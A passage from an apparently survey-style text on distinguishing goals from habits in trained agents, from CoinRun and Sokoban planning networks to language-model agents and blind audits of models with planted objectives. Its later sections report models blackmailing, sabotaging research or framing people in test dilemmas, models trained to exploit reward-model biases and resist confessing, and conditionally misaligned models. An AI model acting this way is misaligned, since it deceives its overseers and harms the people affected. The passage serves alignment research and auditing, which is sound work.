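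Behavior in a third game looks more like habit than pursuit of a goal. Agents earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and they trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the corner of the screen, which it already had. An attraction to things that look like keys explains this mistake better than a goal of having keys does, though either could explain why the agents collected every key.

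Langosco and colleagues formally define a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture predicts its behaviour better than the device mixture does. Langosco and colleagues calculated this comparison only for a gridworld, using paths generated for the purpose. A path to the goal's former location favoured an agent by about 8 million to 1, and a path on which the system got stuck favoured a device by about 14 to 1. They note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their use of the word "goal" for CoinRun is therefore based on the agent's competence rather than on a comparison with habits.

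Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agent ignored a coin in a new place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that concentrates training on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In a maze with cheese, this method worked when only 1% of the available levels placed the cheese away from the corner, while selecting levels at random failed. An evaluator should therefore ask how often training separated the intended goal from whatever usually accompanied it.

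### Preferences between objects

CoinRun offers agents one choice, between the coin and the end of the level. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured hundreds of choices per agent and tried to predict them from the agent's training.

Brown and Young trained agents in 8-by-8 grids where each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The goal was one of 12 objects: a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. They trained one agent on each object, then trained eight copies of each agent, giving each copy a different red or black object as its second goal. This produced 12 agents with one goal and 96 with two. The tests used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or shape. Each agent played 100 episodes with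 each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. An agent might prefer crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$, using the formula that rates chess players:

$$P(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

This is noisy-rational choice in different units. It makes a strong prediction: if an agent chooses A over B three times out of four, and B over C equally often, it should choose A over C nine times out of ten. The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores picked the more popular object in 89.73% of cases. (This average also covers 190 agents from a later part of the study, most of which had trained with a distracting second object in the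 maze.)

Shape usually influenced the agents' preferences more than colour did, with some exceptions, such as an agent trained on red diamonds that went mainly for red things. Crosses had the strongest effect and black, the colour of the walls, the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to find a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young link their result to a known bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the usual kind of network for images. But Langosco and colleagues also used images, so how the objects are drawn probably matters too, and an evaluator can't assume in advance which feature an agent will follow.

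Agents also kept their early goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the new feature. For example, after training on red crosses, an agent that had already learned to seek another red object valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

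### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's prediction method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. An object's value depends on the numbers for its features, and the agent is more likely to go for objects with higher values. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers step by step to make the agent more likely to reach the training goal. It stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, where τ allows for imperfect agents.

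Training on one object also changes the value of others. If φ lists the features of the training goal and φ′ those of another object, the other object's value ends up at

$$v'=v'_0+\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-v_0\right)\frac{\phi'^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi^{\top}SS^{\top}\phi}$$

Here $v_0$ and $v'_0$ are the two values before training, and the fraction measures how similarly the network treats the objects. The matrix $S$ records how quickly the network learns each feature and which features it confuses. Brown and Young estimated a single set of 57 parameters ($S$, τ and a starting value) for all 298 agents.

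With their estimates, the formula gives these values for an agent trained on red crosses and then on red rings. A value of 0 means the agent is as likely to go for the object as to ignore it.

| Object | Before training | After red crosses | After red rings as well | After red rings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | −1.38 | 1.43 | 2.18 | −0.45 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.57 | 0.09 | −1.80 |
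| Red ring | −2.03 | −1.34 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

After the first stage, the agent should choose a blue cross over a red ring about 87% of the time it reaches either. After both stages, it should still go for a lone blue cross about half the time, compared with 14% for an agent that never trained on crosses.

The next table gives the average error of several versions of the method. The error is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

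| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Uses only the last training goal | 0.204 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 |
| Full method | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted directly to each agent's choices | 0.092 |

The last row shows the best result that any method with one score per object could achieve, so the full method covers nearly four-fifths of the distance from guessing to that limit. The full method predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. It did almost as well on training histories that they had not used to fit it. Knowing the earlier goals helped a lot, but knowing their order added very little, even though order clearly affected some agents. Brown and Young trained only one agent per history, with one kind of network and one learning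 algorithm, so the numbers in $S$ are unlikely to apply elsewhere.

### What consistent preferences establish

A network that only heads for whichever object most strongly activates its detectors for red, crosses and so on would pass the consistency test, because how strongly each object attracts it serves as that object's score. The 89.73% result therefore rules out erratic behaviour but not attraction to salient cues.

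The prediction method fits that reading well. As Brown and Young point out, it closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of how animals learn to respond to signals. That model predicts *blocking*, in which an animal that already expects food after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. Similarly, the agents that had already learned to seek red then learned little about crosses. An agent could also acquire goals by this process, so the pattern isn't evidence against goals. To distinguish goals from habits, an experimenter would have to change the value of reaching an object or make the preferred object harder to reach.

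One such test uses distance. An agent that weighs outcomes should respond to how many steps away an object is, while an agent following a cue may respond to how close the object looks. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 area. They recorded its choices in about 5,000 mazes at the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. Three distances predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. Since the agent can't walk through walls, this suggests that it was responding to a cue. But it then navigated the maze to whichever place it had chosen, so a cue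 may select the destination while something more flexible finds the route.

Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that, about halfway through, 11 of its 128 channels (grids of activity that roughly correspond to the maze) tracked the cheese. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. This shows that the network uses these channels, but the change resembles adding a false piece of cheese to the screen, which would also draw a network that is merely attracted to the sight of cheese.

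### Plans inside a Sokoban network

To show that a network plans, researchers need to find and change something that isn't on the screen, such as the moves it is going to make. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

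The network learned by a model-free method and has no built-in model of the game. It is recurrent and runs through its three layers three times before each move. Earlier work had found that it solves more levels if it has to wait before its first move, which suggests planning but could also come from elaborate habits. Bush and colleagues therefore looked for plans, signs that the network evaluates them, and evidence that they affect its behaviour.

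They began with probes, small classifiers that read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever. Another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that the network stored for that square in one layer. The probes did far better than similar ones given the board itself, so the network had already computed much of the answer.

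Together, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network starts on an obvious route and replaces it when it turns out to be blocked. When they made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if the network was improving a plan.

For the third part, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the player normally takes, and a longer one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the direction that leads into the longer route at the square where that route starts. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the whole level by the longer route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with random patterns. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each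 kind.

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, probably because many disturbances can push the player off the short route, and their success rate varied widely. This makes the result for boxes in the first layer fairly weak, but the other results are hard to explain unless the network uses the stored moves to choose its actions.

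Planning can also explain behaviour that looks like an idle habit. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level. Training encourages this circling, which gives the network more time to compute.

### How the network builds its plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. They found that individual channels store the plan directly. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right. Erasing what 59 such channels had carried over from earlier computation lowered the network's success rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Editing the channels for the player's movements changed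 the next move in 53.2% of attempts, compared with 20.7% for edits based on probes. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes relied partly on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases it, so another path can take its place. When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. The main parts of this procedure also appeared in four other networks trained separately.

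This also explained why the network tends to take short routes, which its behaviour alone had left open. Short paths usually win because they connect first, and the stored paths don't get weaker as they get longer. Since each step carried a penalty of 0.1 in training, an observer would naturally infer from the short routes that the network values saving steps. Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make the network take the longer of two routes, which such an observer would not have expected.

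They describe the network as a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, and say that its learned values differ harmlessly from the training reward. The evidence for an internal search is strong, but the goal is less flexible than the search. If pushing boxes onto targets stopped earning reward, nothing on the screen would change, so the frozen network would presumably keep planning routes to the targets. It can adapt to a new layout but cannot take into account that the outcome is now worthless. The robot that relied on stored predictions could adjust to a change in the outcome's value but not to a new layout. An evaluator who finds a planner therefore still doesn't know whether the system will respond to devaluation.

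### Using internal evidence when behaviour is ambiguous

The same approach could help with CoinRun. If the agent plans, its activity should represent moves it hasn't made yet, and editing its representation of a distant part of the route should change the moves it makes before getting there. Editing only the next move would be weak evidence of planning, because every network has to represent its next move somewhere. The CoinRun networks are not recurrent, but that doesn't rule out planning, since Bush and colleagues also found evidence of it in a non-recurrent Sokoban network.

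Failing to find a plan would be much weaker evidence. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such methods assume a network stores its goals in a form that probes can detect. This assumption held in Sokoban partly because the network's activity is laid out like the board, so the researchers could guess what to look for on each square. Bush and colleagues leave open whether more general networks learn to plan in more general environments.

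AI agents can already do part of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans. The agents had no web access and were not shown the 2025 paper, but on average they recovered 75.8% of its 11 main findings. The paper may have been in the models' training data, but the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings in other research systems, so memory alone can't explain the result. The agents were better at finding what the network represented than at changing its behaviour through those representations, and they missed the search from both ends. An evaluator could use such agents to look for candidate plans, but would still have to check that editing those plans changes what the network does.

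## Language-model agents given a known goal

Someone who gives a language-model agent a task in words knows the intended goal, but still has to find out whether the agent works towards it or falls back on responses it learned in training. Failure alone doesn't settle this, because an agent can fail at a task it is fully trying to do.

### Willingness and ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its skills. Their score is

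$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average result on the task, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best average result that a system with the model's skills could get. A score of 1 means that the model uses its skills fully, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task that it does badly.

Suppose a model has to pick the taller of two blocks, which are 8.5 and 8 centimetres high, using a ruler whose readings have a standard deviation of 10% of the true height. When its only task is to estimate heights, it averages nine readings of each block, which is enough to identify the taller one 90.1% of the time. When the choice is part of a larger task, it takes one reading of each and is right 66.6% of the time. Random choice would be right 50% of the time, so the model's score is (66.6 − 50)/(90.1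 − 50), or about 0.41.

Everitt and colleagues' tasks involve three to five blocks and, where the heights are unknown, a ruler with this much noise.

| Task | What the model has to do | Skills measured separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out their heights, choosing the best |
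| Plan and execute | Build those towers as well, with a 20% chance at each step of a random action and a 20% chance of irrelevant text | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All five |

To estimate $R_c$, the researchers measured each skill and then simulated a model that used all of them. For the first task, the simulation starts with the true block heights, adds errors like those the model made when it only had to estimate a height, and builds a tower from the two blocks with the largest estimated heights. $R_c$ is the average true height of the towers over 10,000 repetitions.

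The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Most did not fully use their skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short on the first and last tasks. Often the problem was that the models measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each height once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and continued without taking more.

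The score also differs from performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. They therefore scored lower on that task than their skills would suggest.

Longer text does not fully explain why models do worse on larger tasks. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" also improved its results, though they stayed well below what its skills allowed.

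A low score fits both the goal and habit hypotheses. A model that measures each block once might have a habit of answering quickly, or it might be weighing accuracy against a trained preference for short answers. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt and that other trained goals may compete with it. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by increasing the penalty for mistakes, since a model that weighs accuracy against brevity should then measure more.

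A high score fits both hypotheses, as did the behavior of the left-turning robot whose charger never moved. Everitt and colleagues point out a similar problem with another of their measures, the number of readings a model takes before giving an estimate. A high count can come from persistence, but models also sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. Still, the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the score measures something fairly stable about a model, at least when it is stacking blocks.

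### A key that opens nothing

Arghal and colleagues changed the surroundings while keeping the stated goal the same. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that received a grid as text and chose one move at a time. They prompted it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The share of moves that were among the best available fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in grids without walls to 66.6% in mazes.

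Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance. The researchers conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

That conclusion may be too strong, because a habit can be missed when results are averaged. If the original grids didn't favor either direction overall, an agent that tended to move right would do better on some grids than on their mirror images and worse on others, and the differences would cancel out. A better test would check whether the agent's performance differs more between a grid and its mirror image than between repeated runs of the same grid, regardless of which version it does better on.

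The experiments with keys were more revealing.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Best moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key opens a door that blocks the way | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

When a door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, so it could evidently pursue a means to an end. But it also took the key in 17% of runs without a door, and 75% of its non-optimal moves in those grids went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and did not always suppress this association in favour of the stated goal. The key-collecting agents in the chest mazes behaved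 similarly, but GPT-OSS-20B would have learned its association in earlier training on other material.

Some of the detours may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the agent read its instructions carelessly. Even when the grid contained no door, the prompt explained that keys open doors and told the agent to fetch the key first if a door was in the way. The 75% figure should also be compared with a baseline, because in an open grid about half of all possible moves bring an agent closer to any given square. Among moves away from the goal, that share could be higher, depending on where the key is.

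Removing the paragraph about keys and replacing the letter K with a neutral symbol, one change at a time, would show which influence matters. Outcome devaluation would take more preparation, since Schulz and Scheuber's design begins by training the agent with rewards. Even without these tests, the existing results fit a mixture of goal pursuit and habit better than either alone. The goal in the prompt explains nearly all of the agent's moves, and an attraction to keys explains some of the rest.

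### Does the agent act on its map?

An agent that misreads the grid can make a wrong move even when it is pursuing the goal. To look for such cases, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The best probes correctly identified about 70% of squares overall and 75.7% in the 11-by-11 grids. They identified walls poorly but located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

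The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were correct on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

But moves that were right only in the true grid were at least as common as moves that were right only on the decoded map. According to the paper's figures, about 8.6% of all moves in the 7-by-7 grids were right only in the true grid, and about 1.3% were right only on the decoded map. In the 15-by-15 grids, each share was about 13%. If the decoded map matched the agent's beliefs exactly, it should predict the agent's moves better than the true grid does. Many of the disagreements must therefore be probe errors, and some wrong moves will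 match a faulty map by chance. The 57.9% figure is reasonable evidence that mistaken beliefs cause some failures, but it doesn't measure how many.

The activity also contained some information about later moves. A decoder predicted the agent's first move correctly in 41.5% of cases using activity from before the model reasoned, and in 66.5% using activity from afterwards. With the earlier activity, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline because real routes often continue in the same direction.

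To test whether the agent uses this information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers always changed the move, but doing so at the positions where the model reads the grid is almost the same as showing it a different grid. So nobody has yet established that the decoded map guides the agent's choices. The information may be spread over several layers, as Arghal and colleagues suspect, or the model may rely on something the probes did not find.

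*Goal Encoding in LLMs* provides stronger causal evidence, from a different model that wrote short programs. The prompt listed several sub-tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. The goal heads are attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Using only the output of 122 of these heads, the researchers correctly described the next sub-task about 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they transferred this output from a Python program to a C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ about 87% of the time. The output therefore specifies what to do but not the exact code to write, which makes it more like a goal than a stored phrase.

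The model seems to keep re-reading the task description and comparing it with the code written so far, rather than holding this goal in memory. When the researchers altered what the heads read from the description, the model switched to the other sub-task about 94% of the time. They also found that models of this size don't reliably persist when something unexpected gets in the way, which makes this a limited kind of goal pursuit.

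### Correct beliefs and wrong moves

Mistaken beliefs can't explain a wrong move by an agent that knew better. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for such moves by GPT-OSS-20B. They used a single 9-by-9 grid in which the agent had to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach the goal, and they recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs. Probes estimated what the agent believed about its position, the key and the door. A form of inverse reinforcement learning estimated how much it valued each situation. The *belief-action gap* is the value the agent gives up by not choosing the best action for its own beliefs:

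$$\text{gap}(a)=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $q$ gives the agent's estimated beliefs about its situation $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the situation that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the estimated value of that situation.

Suppose a robot is 80% sure that its charger is on the left, and reaching the charger is worth 1. Turning left has an expected value of 0.8 and turning right has 0.2, so a robot that turns right has a gap of 0.6. If it turns left, the gap is zero even if the charger is on the right, because turning left was the best choice given what the robot believed.

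The language model's average gap fell from 0.467 when it had to choose at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' accuracy at locating the agent also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have brought the agent's moves closer to its estimated beliefs without giving it a clearer picture of where it was. Arghal and colleagues likewise found that their map was harder to recover after reasoning.

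These averages depend on a rather poor estimate of what the agent values. The value model predicted 29.2% of moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. Okcu and colleagues also fitted separate value models for the two conditions, so part of the drop could come from a difference in scale. The gap still narrowed when they repeated the analysis with other settings for choice noise, but this doesn't make the value models more accurate.

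Asking the model questions gives more direct evidence. In three decisions that Okcu and colleagues selected for study, the agent moved into a wall even though the model, when asked separately, correctly answered that the way was blocked. They also tracked the model's preferred move and its answers to six questions about the current situation while it reasoned. In the decisions where they had both records, the preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of these changes came with any of the six answers becoming right or wrong. Of 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, 66 happened while all six answers were correct.

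The six questions covered only adjacent walls, the key and the door, so an agent could answer them all correctly and still be wrong about the route. Asking a question may also prompt the model to work out something it did not use when it chose its move. A wrong move despite a correct belief doesn't necessarily come from habit, because noisy-rational choice also predicts occasional mistakes.

One result looks more like a habit. Before reasoning, the model gave "right" an average probability of 0.66 when it eventually went right, but gave its eventual move only 0.14 when it went up or down. The layout never changed, so right may often have been a sensible first guess. But the agent may also have a default response that it needs reasoning to correct. Running the test without reasoning in mirror-image grids could reveal such a default.

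The reasoning text strongly influenced the model's choice of move. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that fitted the actual prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that called the model's second-choice move correct made it switch to that move in every case where its probability for the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. These switches don't show that the agent lacks a goal, because the added sentence reads like the agent's own conclusion about the best move, and an agent trying to reach the goal would have reason to act on it.

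Changing the model's internal activity was much less effective. The researchers had located activity that indicated how decided the model was, but pushing it towards a chosen move worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the activity for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8%. An evaluator who can read an agent's beliefs may still be unable to predict or control what it does with them.

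### How widely training carries over

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, also provides evidence. Developers can train a model to behave better in one type of situation and then see where else its behaviour improves. If the model has learned a habit, its behaviour should improve wherever the habit's cue appears, whereas if it has acquired a goal, its behaviour should improve even in unfamiliar settings, as long as it recognises that the goal is relevant.

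*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) offers a useful scale for judging how far an improvement transfers: to new scenarios within the same benchmark, to a different domain, or to a different task format, such as from answering questions to acting as an agent. It also includes open-ended audits, in which an auditor invents new situations.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training for Anthropic's Claude models. Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI could advance its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Most of the results below come from further training Claude Sonnet 4.

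| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

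The small improvement in the second row is surprising, since every example showed an AI declining an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. Adding reasons helped far more. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test after training on such dilemmas. In situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

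In the advice data, a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, so the model never practised refusing to blackmail anyone. The training still reduced misbehaviour when Claude was acting on its own, and the resulting model had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the separate audit. Training on material unlike the test was not enough by itself, because the quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, misbehaviour on the tests was 19% instead of about 1%.

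In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Narrow transfer suggests that a model has learned to respond to features of the training scenes. But a model with a good general aim might also fail to recognise that the aim applies in a new situation, just as a robot might not register that its charger has moved. Broad transfer counts against a narrow habit, but the model may still be following a habit triggered by a broad cue. For example, the advice data may have taught Claude to list ethical objections whenever it is given a dilemma.

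Suppose a model with a general aim of acting ethically would improve on a very different audit with probability 0.8, while a model that had only learned to refuse in familiar scenes would improve with probability 0.1. An improvement then favours the general aim over the narrow habit by 8 to 1. If a broad habit of listing objections would produce the same improvement with probability 0.7, the Bayes factor between the aim and that habit is only about 1.1. A case where the usual cautious response would cause harm could help distinguish the aim from the broad habit. Kutasov and colleagues had no independent record of what their models had learned, unlike researchers who audit models with planted goals.

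One finding by Kutasov and colleagues looks like dependence on a cue. In a version of the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. They think that under a different name, the model stops acting as the character it learned in safety training and instead draws on what it learned in earlier training about how AIs in stories behave.

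Bad behaviour can depend on a cue too. Training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes GPT-4o models that were trained this way and then trained on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. After the full 10,000, one model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when the prompt resembled the original coding data, a substantial share of its answers to two of the eight questions were still misaligned. An evaluator who knows how a model was trained should therefore repeat her tests with cues from that training as well as in unfamiliar settings.

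## Blind audits of models with planted goals

To measure how often a test for goals is right, researchers have to try it on models whose goals they already know. The test's hit rate is the share of models with the goal that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of models without the goal that it flags. Ordinary training leaves no record of which goals a model acquired, so researchers train a behaviour into a model on purpose, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

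### A model that exploits its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind. Many language models learn partly from a *reward model*, a network that scores their answers in place of human judges. The planted objective was to exploit the reward model's biases and hide this from users.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training. The model first read made-up documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It then learned, from examples and by reinforcement, to exploit most of these biases. Finally, it learned to resist attempts to make it confess.

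*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that one successful technique used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into more readable features. The model had been trained not to confess, but some prompts got around this training. When it had to continue a third-person description of the assistant, it revealed something about the biases in 11.4% of samples.

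Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and the same people can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* avoids these problems by using AI agents as auditors. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to success. The researchers developed the agents on this same auditing task, so they may succeed less often on other models.

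### One goal or many quirks

A model that puts chocolate in salad dressing, writes 7 as 7.0 and ends its answers with film recommendations might be pursuing a high score from the reward model, or it might have a separate habit for each of the reward model's biases. To distinguish these explanations, Marks and colleagues left some biases out of the second stage of training, so the model was trained on descriptions of them but never trained to exploit them. If the model is pursuing a high score, it should exploit these biases too, whereas separate habits shouldn't extend to them.

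In the replication, the result depended on the training method. One version, trained on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, exploited the five held-out biases substantially more than it had after only reading the documents. Another version, trained to imitate high-scoring answers, exploited them less than before, although it had learned the practised biases. That decrease may not mean much, because Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues suspect that some training examples left out a held-out bias where it could have appeared, which would have taught the imitating model to avoid it.

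Passing the test isn't conclusive either, because a general habit of doing whatever the documents describe would also extend to the held-out biases. A second test is closer to the devaluation experiments. The model reads a news article that reveals a new preference, such as one for bullet points, and attributes it either to a reward model or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model pursuing a high score should follow the preference more often when it is the reward model's. In the original model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the replication it barely grew, and the margins of error largely overlapped. The evidence for a goal is therefore fairly good for the original model and weak for the replication. An experimenter could go further by telling the model that the reward model no longer favors chocolate, then asking for a salad dressing recipe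 to see whether the model still adds it.

The researchers also found a feature inside the replicated model that was active when the model exploited several different biases and when it read the documents about them. This suggests that the behaviours have something in common internally. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not change the feature to see whether the model would stop exploiting the biases.

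### Hit rates in larger collections

*AuditBench* contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Each model learned its behaviour either from example conversations or from documents describing it, and then received weaker or stronger training not to confess to it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

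| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues plain text, from prompts by a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, from prompts by a helper model | 53.2% |
| The helper model writes the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

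Without the helper model, the three best tools were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it slightly for models with the stronger training. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool added more than 2.1 percentage points.

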